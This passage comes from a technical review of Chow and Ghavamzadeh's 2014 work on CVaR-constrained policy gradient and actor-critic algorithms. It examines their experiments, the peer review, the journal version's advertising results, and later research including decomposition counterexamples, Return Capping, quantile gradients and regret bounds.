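Every risk-limited policy in the table has a CVaR below its limit. The limit was 40 in the conference paper, and in the July version it was 1.9 for policy gradient and 2.5 for actor-critic. At a local saddle point, a CVaR below the limit means that λ is 0, so the policy must be a local minimum of the mean loss alone. Yet in the conference results, the risk-limited policies have clearly higher mean losses than those trained without a limit. They may be poor local minima, or training may have stopped before reaching a saddle point.

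Chow and colleagues repeated the stopping experiment with new settings, again found policies well within the limit, and called this "a problem of local optimality". They point out that combining the risk-averse policy with the risk-neutral one can use the remaining allowance and lower the mean, as randomly mixing the risky and safe policies did in the first section.

The step sizes for policy gradient in the July version also suggest that the algorithm was far from the conditions in the theorem. At update i, Chow and Ghavamzadeh used 0.1/i for λ, 0.05/i^0.8 for θ and 0.01/i^0.55 for ν. The theorem requires ν to have the largest step size and λ the smallest, which is eventually true, but the order is reversed at the start. The step size for ν overtakes the one for θ only at update 625. When training ends at update 1,000, it is only about 12% larger, whereas the proof treats ν as settled before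 θ moves at all.

### The reviewers and the rival method

All three conference reviewers found the experiments weak. One wrote that the differences between the algorithms were very small. That comment fits the July results much better than the published ones, so Chow and Ghavamzadeh probably replaced the results after the review. They described the experiments as a proof of concept and said they had not spent much time tuning them. They agreed that a harder problem in which risk matters would improve the paper.

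Two reviewers raised the policy gradient method of Tamar, Glassner and Mannor. The first asked for a direct comparison, and the second noted that Tamar and his coauthors had tested their method on Tetris. Chow and Ghavamzadeh replied that the two policy gradient algorithms were so similar that their own experiment had in effect evaluated both. They also doubted that Tetris, which has discrete scores, suited a method derived for continuous losses. The first reviewer withdrew the request because Tamar and his coauthors had revised their paper after the conference deadline.

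Chow and Ghavamzadeh had written that the rival method of Tamar and his coauthors had no convergence proof, but a reviewer found one in the current version of the rival paper. Chow and Ghavamzadeh replied that the version of 15 April 2014, the only one available before the deadline, had no proof, and that the one added on 29 June was incomplete. In their view, it applied a general theorem without checking the theorem's conditions. The reviewer accepted the explanation about the dates, and the published paper instead says "no comprehensive convergence proof". Chow and Ghavamzadeh's own proof has a similar fault, since it relies on a theorem about several time-scales that requires gradual change, a condition they assert but do not prove.

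## What did later research keep, improve and replace?

### The journal version

The 2014 paper used a single loss for both the objective and the CVaR limit. In the 2017 journal version, Chow and colleagues separated the cost to minimize from the cost to limit, so a delivery robot, for example, could minimize travel time while limiting the CVaR of damage. The algorithms hardly change, except that the number s in the augmented state now tracks the cost to limit.

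They also added chance constraints, which cap the probability that this cost reaches a fixed level. They recommend VaR, the basis of these constraints, when failure is a definite event, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. The user sets the level, so the algorithm doesn't need to learn ν. It adds the same penalty, λ, to every run that reaches the level, however far the run exceeds it.

That flat penalty can leave the worst losses uncontrolled. A new version of the stopping experiment allowed at most 5% of losses to reach 3. The actor-critic policy trained under this limit met it, with a VaR of 2.30, but its CVaR was 4.01, compared with 3.33 for the policy trained without a limit. Its mean loss was also higher (1.82 against 1.11).

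The other new experiment used an Adobe simulator of online advertising, trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website, that describes each user by 31 numbers. At each of 15 steps, the policy picks one of four classes of advertisement, and a click earns 1, with a discount factor of 0.98. The goal was to maximize the average number of discounted clicks per user while keeping the average of the worst 5% of outcomes at 0.12 or higher. Chow and colleagues used 1,000,000 sample runs.

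| Algorithm | Mean | Standard deviation | Reported CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no risk limit | 0.396 | 1.898 | 0.037 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 0.287 | 0.914 | 0.126 |
| Actor-critic, no risk limit | 0.581 | 2.778 | 0 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 0.253 | 0.634 | 0.137 |

The figures Chow and colleagues report contradict their conclusion that their algorithms keep worst-case revenue above a preset target. A click is worth at least 0.98¹⁴, or about 0.75, even at the last step, so a mean of 0.287 implies that at most 38% of users click. The worst 5% of outcomes therefore average zero. The same holds for the other three policies, so none of the four meets the target of 0.12.

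The reported CVaR figures fit the average over all users except the best 5%. The likely cause is a mix-up over the confidence level. The paper sets it to 0.05 here, which under its definition of CVaR makes the "tail" the worst 95% of outcomes. On this reading, the risk-limited algorithms did not protect against rare bad outcomes, but spread clicks over more users and lowered the mean by 28% and 56%.

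### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) minimized CVaR itself instead of limiting it. They proved that a policy's CVaR equals the highest mean loss an adversary can cause by distorting the transition probabilities within a limit. If the tail is a fraction 1/η of outcomes, the adversary may multiply the probability of each transition, but the product of the multipliers along any run cannot exceed η.

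The risky policy from the first section, for example, loses 100 with probability 0.02, 10 with probability 0.08 and otherwise nothing. For a tail of 5%, η is 20. The adversary raises the probability of losing 100 by the full factor of 20, to 0.4, and puts the remaining 0.6 on the loss of 10. The mean becomes 40 + 6 = 46, which is the CVaR calculated earlier. A policy with a low CVaR therefore performs acceptably even when the model of the process is somewhat wrong.

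To find such a policy, Chow, Tamar and colleagues used value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. They too added a number to the state, but theirs is the tail fraction that currently applies. At each step, the adversary divides this fraction among the possible next states. Because the fraction lies between 0 and 1, they could compute values on a grid of fractions and interpolate between them. They claimed that a fine enough grid brings the result as close as desired to the global optimum, for all confidence levels at once. This claim was much stronger than the 2014 one, which was convergence to a local optimum.

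They tested the method on a map with 3,312 free positions and 80 obstacles, where 5% of moves go in a random direction. After training the policies on this map, they shifted obstacles at random and ran 400 trials. The policy that ignored risk failed in over 120 of them, and the policy trained on the worst 11% of outcomes failed in five. On successful routes, the safer policy's average cost was only 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1).

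### The error in the 2015 method

Ghavamzadeh later helped refute the optimality claim. He co-authored *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023), which gives a counterexample with a single decision. He and his co-authors credit comments by Chow with inspiring the work.

Their example uses rewards, so higher values are better, and CVaR is the average over the worst half of outcomes. A run starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 1, the decision-maker can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. In state 2, the reward is always 10. The certain reward gives a CVaR of 0 and the gamble gives −14, so the best possible CVaR is 0. The 2015 method gives 4, which no policy can achieve.

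The 2015 method goes wrong by changing the order of the choices. In the true problem, the decision-maker commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst distortion for it. The adversary gives state 1 a probability of 0.4 against the gamble, for a value of −14, and a probability of 1 against the certain reward, for a value of 0. The 2015 method lets the action depend on the current tail fraction, which reveals the adversary's choice. The decision-maker can then choose the certain reward when the probability is 0.4 (value 6) and the gamble when it is 1 (value 40). The adversary does best with 0.6, where both actions give 4. A finer grid does not remove this error.

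For a fixed policy, the decomposition gives the correct CVaR, and the equivalence between CVaR and worst-case model errors still holds. The method fails only when it optimizes the policy. Hau and colleagues state that this problem does not affect methods that track accumulated rewards, including the one in Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 paper. These methods minimize over both θ and ν, so the order of the two searches doesn't matter. This supports the 2014 paper's use of an augmented state but doesn't resolve the separate gaps in the convergence proofs.

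Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, constructed an MDP in which no single policy based on the current tail fraction is optimal for every starting fraction. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level, which they say methods based on accumulated returns do.

### Improving the augmented state

Both papers report the common objection that tracking accumulated cost adds a continuous number that can grow without bound. Muni and colleagues proved that limiting this number to a fixed interval loses nothing. With costs in place of rewards, this is the interval in which the 2014 algorithms keep ν. Muni and colleagues' value iteration has a proven error bound on a grid of values within the interval. One training run covers all risk levels because each level corresponds to a different starting value.

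Muni and colleagues also penalized excess losses as they occur. Suppose that the allowance is 10, there is no discounting, and a run has costs of 8, 5 and 4. Bäuerle and Ott's formulation penalizes the whole excess of 7 at the end. Muni and colleagues penalize each step for the excess it adds, here 0, 3 and 4. The total is the same, but the learning algorithm can link each penalty to the step that caused it sooner. Chow and Ghavamzadeh's final penalty has the same form, so this change would work for their actor-critic algorithms too.

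### Wasted runs and vanishing gradients

A better state does not help with the shortage of data from the tail. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), the effective sample size for a CVaR constraint is the number of runs times the tail fraction. Chow and colleagues left this problem to future work in their journal version and suggested importance sampling, which draws bad outcomes more often and reweights them to compensate.

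Chow and Ghavamzadeh returned to the problem in a 2022 paper with Ido Greenberg and Shie Mannor. Their method samples high-risk situations more often. Luo and Delage write in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) that this requires at least partial control over the environment's randomness. A gradient that uses only the worst runs cannot learn from good actions in the others, a related weakness that the 2022 paper named "blindness to success."

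The gradient can even vanish. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor's estimator multiplies the score of each run in the tail by the difference between its return and the threshold. Suppose that 10% of runs fail with the same return of −100 and that the tail is 5%. The threshold is then −100, and so is the return of every run in the tail. All the differences are therefore zero, and the policy does not change, however bad it is.

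Chow and Ghavamzadeh's objective is less vulnerable because it includes the mean loss, to which every run contributes, but its risk term has the same weakness. If ν equals the worst loss and many runs share that loss, the excess over ν is zero in every run, so raising λ has no effect on θ.

### Return Capping

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the runs but reduces any return above a cap C to C, and maximizes the average. The paper proves that this also maximizes CVaR if C is the value-at-risk of the policy with the best CVaR. Under any policy, the outcomes in the worst tail can then average no more than the best possible CVaR, and each of the others can contribute at most C. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits.

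The capped return equals C − (C − R)⁺, where R is the original return and C is the cap, so the method amounts to Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a fixed threshold. For the same threshold, capping the good runs gives the same average gradient as discarding them, because adding a constant to every run's weight doesn't change that average.

The practical gains must come from other parts of the method. Mead and colleagues divide the capped return into rewards for single steps, so a critic can evaluate individual actions. They also set a minimum for the cap, which can be higher than the current policy's value-at-risk. More runs then fall below the cap and differ from one another, so the gradient is less likely to vanish.

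The Return Capping paper compared its method with Tamar's original gradient and with a stronger baseline that applies PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, only to the worst runs.

| Task | Tail | Return Capping | Methods that use only the worst runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six bets, each with a 0.8 chance of winning | 20% | Best CVaR | Original gradient learns never to bet |
| Driving through a road network | 5% | Similar to PPO | PPO fails to reach the goal in 2 of 8 training runs |
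| Guarded maze, continuous positions | 5% | Finds the safe route in 6 of 6 training runs | PPO finds it in 2 of 6; original gradient never reaches the goal |
| Guarded maze, discrete positions | 20% | Finds the safe route in about half as many steps as PPO | PPO finds it consistently |
| Lunar Lander, with a risky side | 20% | Lands on the safe side | PPO does too, but is overly cautious |

The method is sensitive to the minimum cap. In both mazes, the theoretically correct cap worked worst, and training settled on the short route past the guard. In Lunar Lander, the cap that worked came from a policy trained without regard to risk, and training that policy took 400,000 extra steps.

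### Quantile gradients

CVaR is the average of the value-at-risk over all levels in the tail. Luo and Delage's objective is a weighted sum of CVaR and this average. Since the two are equal, the weights do not change the objective, but the average gives another way to estimate the gradient.

Step-by-step optimization, which failed for CVaR in 2015, works for value-at-risk. Hau and colleagues proved this in the same paper as their counterexample. For value-at-risk, dividing the tail fraction among the next states and choosing the policy are both maximizations, so their order does not matter. Luo and Delage therefore train a neural network to predict the quantiles of the future return in each state. The network learns from every step of every run, including successful runs.

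The researchers tested the method on three tasks, training each method ten times and sampling only 20 episodes per update. In the maze task, they set the tail at 10%, so the ordinary CVaR gradient uses about two of those 20 episodes.

- In the maze, one cell on the short route gives a random reward with a standard deviation of 30. The ordinary CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return Capping achieved high returns but did not take the safe detour in every training run. The quantile method quickly settled on the detour.
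- In Lunar Lander, landing on the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 100. Only the quantile method ended with almost all landings on the left, and it had the best CVaR at a 20% tail.
- In a pole-balancing task, noise with a standard deviation of 10 affects the reward at every step on one side. Return Capping earned high returns but did not reliably avoid that side. The quantile method did both.

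Luo and Delage tested their own implementation of Return Capping, without the PPO clipping that Mead and colleagues used, so their results do not show which method is better in general. They also leave open whether their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. Reducing the weight of the quantile part to zero during training leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient, with its usual convergence properties.

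### Guarantees for a finite number of runs

Chow and Ghavamzadeh's theorems give no rate of convergence. Later theory bounds the regret for problems small enough that an algorithm can store a separate estimate for each state and action. Regret is the gap between the best possible CVaR and the CVaR of the policy used in each run, added up over K runs. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the first such bounds for a class of objectives that includes CVaR.

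Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, showed that no algorithm can guarantee that its regret, the total shortfall in CVaR from the best policy over K runs, grows more slowly than √(SAK/τ). Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, τ is the tail fraction, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Halving the average shortfall per run therefore takes about four times as many runs, and halving the tail fraction doubles the number needed for the same accuracy. Their algorithm matched this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when returns had a suitable continuous distribution. Otherwise, its regret bound was larger by a factor of 1/√τ.

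In *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, Chen (2026) proved that the same algorithm achieves the better rate for all return distributions. The bound also contains terms that grow more slowly with K but can be very large. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and a 5% tail, Chen's conditions imply that the main term dominates only after about 6 × 10¹¹ runs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

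The algorithm tracks the remaining allowance, as the 2014 actor-critic algorithms do, but it maximizes CVaR alone and assumes the reward distributions are known. The bounds therefore do not apply to a policy gradient with a learned multiplier λ.

Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, proved a convergence rate for a policy gradient algorithm. After T updates with r samples each, the error is of order 1/√T + 1/√r. This error measures how far the algorithm is from a point where the gradient vanishes, which need not be a global optimum. The risk in their problem comes from not knowing the model's parameters, whereas the risk in Chow and Ghavamzadeh's comes from chance within a run.

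### CVaR at every step

Some researchers study a different objective, iterated CVaR, which applies the risk measure again at each step. The value of a state is then the current cost plus γ times the CVaR of the next state's value. Chow and Ghavamzadeh constrain static CVaR, which applies the measure once, to the total cost.

In the two-step example from the first section, minimizing static CVaR means taking the gamble after a first cost of 20. Minimizing iterated CVaR means always choosing the certain payment, because the second step is evaluated without regard to the first cost. This raises the static CVaR from 24 to 25, but the plan that is best at the start remains best at later steps, and the policy needs only the current state.

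Iterated CVaR also discourages a policy from entering a dangerous state at any point, even if the total return would remain acceptable. Muni and colleagues object that it can be too conservative and does not necessarily correspond to the tail of the total return.

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) assume a simulator that can draw the next state for any chosen state and action. They prove that about SA / ((1 − γ)⁴τ²ε²) samples are enough to come within ε of the optimum, and that some problems require at least (1 − γτ)SA / ((1 − γ)⁴τε²). Both bounds scale the same way with S, A and ε, but the gap between them widens as the tail fraction τ shrinks. At τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, they differ by a factor of about 21, ignoring constants and logarithms.

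### Which parts later authors use

Hau and colleagues cite the 2014 paper, together with Bäuerle and Ott's, for tracking the accumulated return, as do Godbout and Durand. Wang, Lin and Zhou cite the 2014 paper as an early policy gradient method and treat the problem it addresses as a special case of their own.

The newer CVaR policy gradient methods, by Mead and colleagues and by Luo and Delage, take their gradient estimator from Tamar, Glassner and Mannor rather than from Chow and Ghavamzadeh. Luo and Delage credit the augmented state to Bäuerle and Ott and do not cite the 2014 paper. Mead and colleagues cite only the journal version, as an example of work on value-at-risk. Both methods maximize CVaR alone, with no Lagrange multiplier and no loss tolerance for the user to set. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, by contrast, analyzes CVaR as a limit on cost, using Rockafellar and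 Uryasev's formula.
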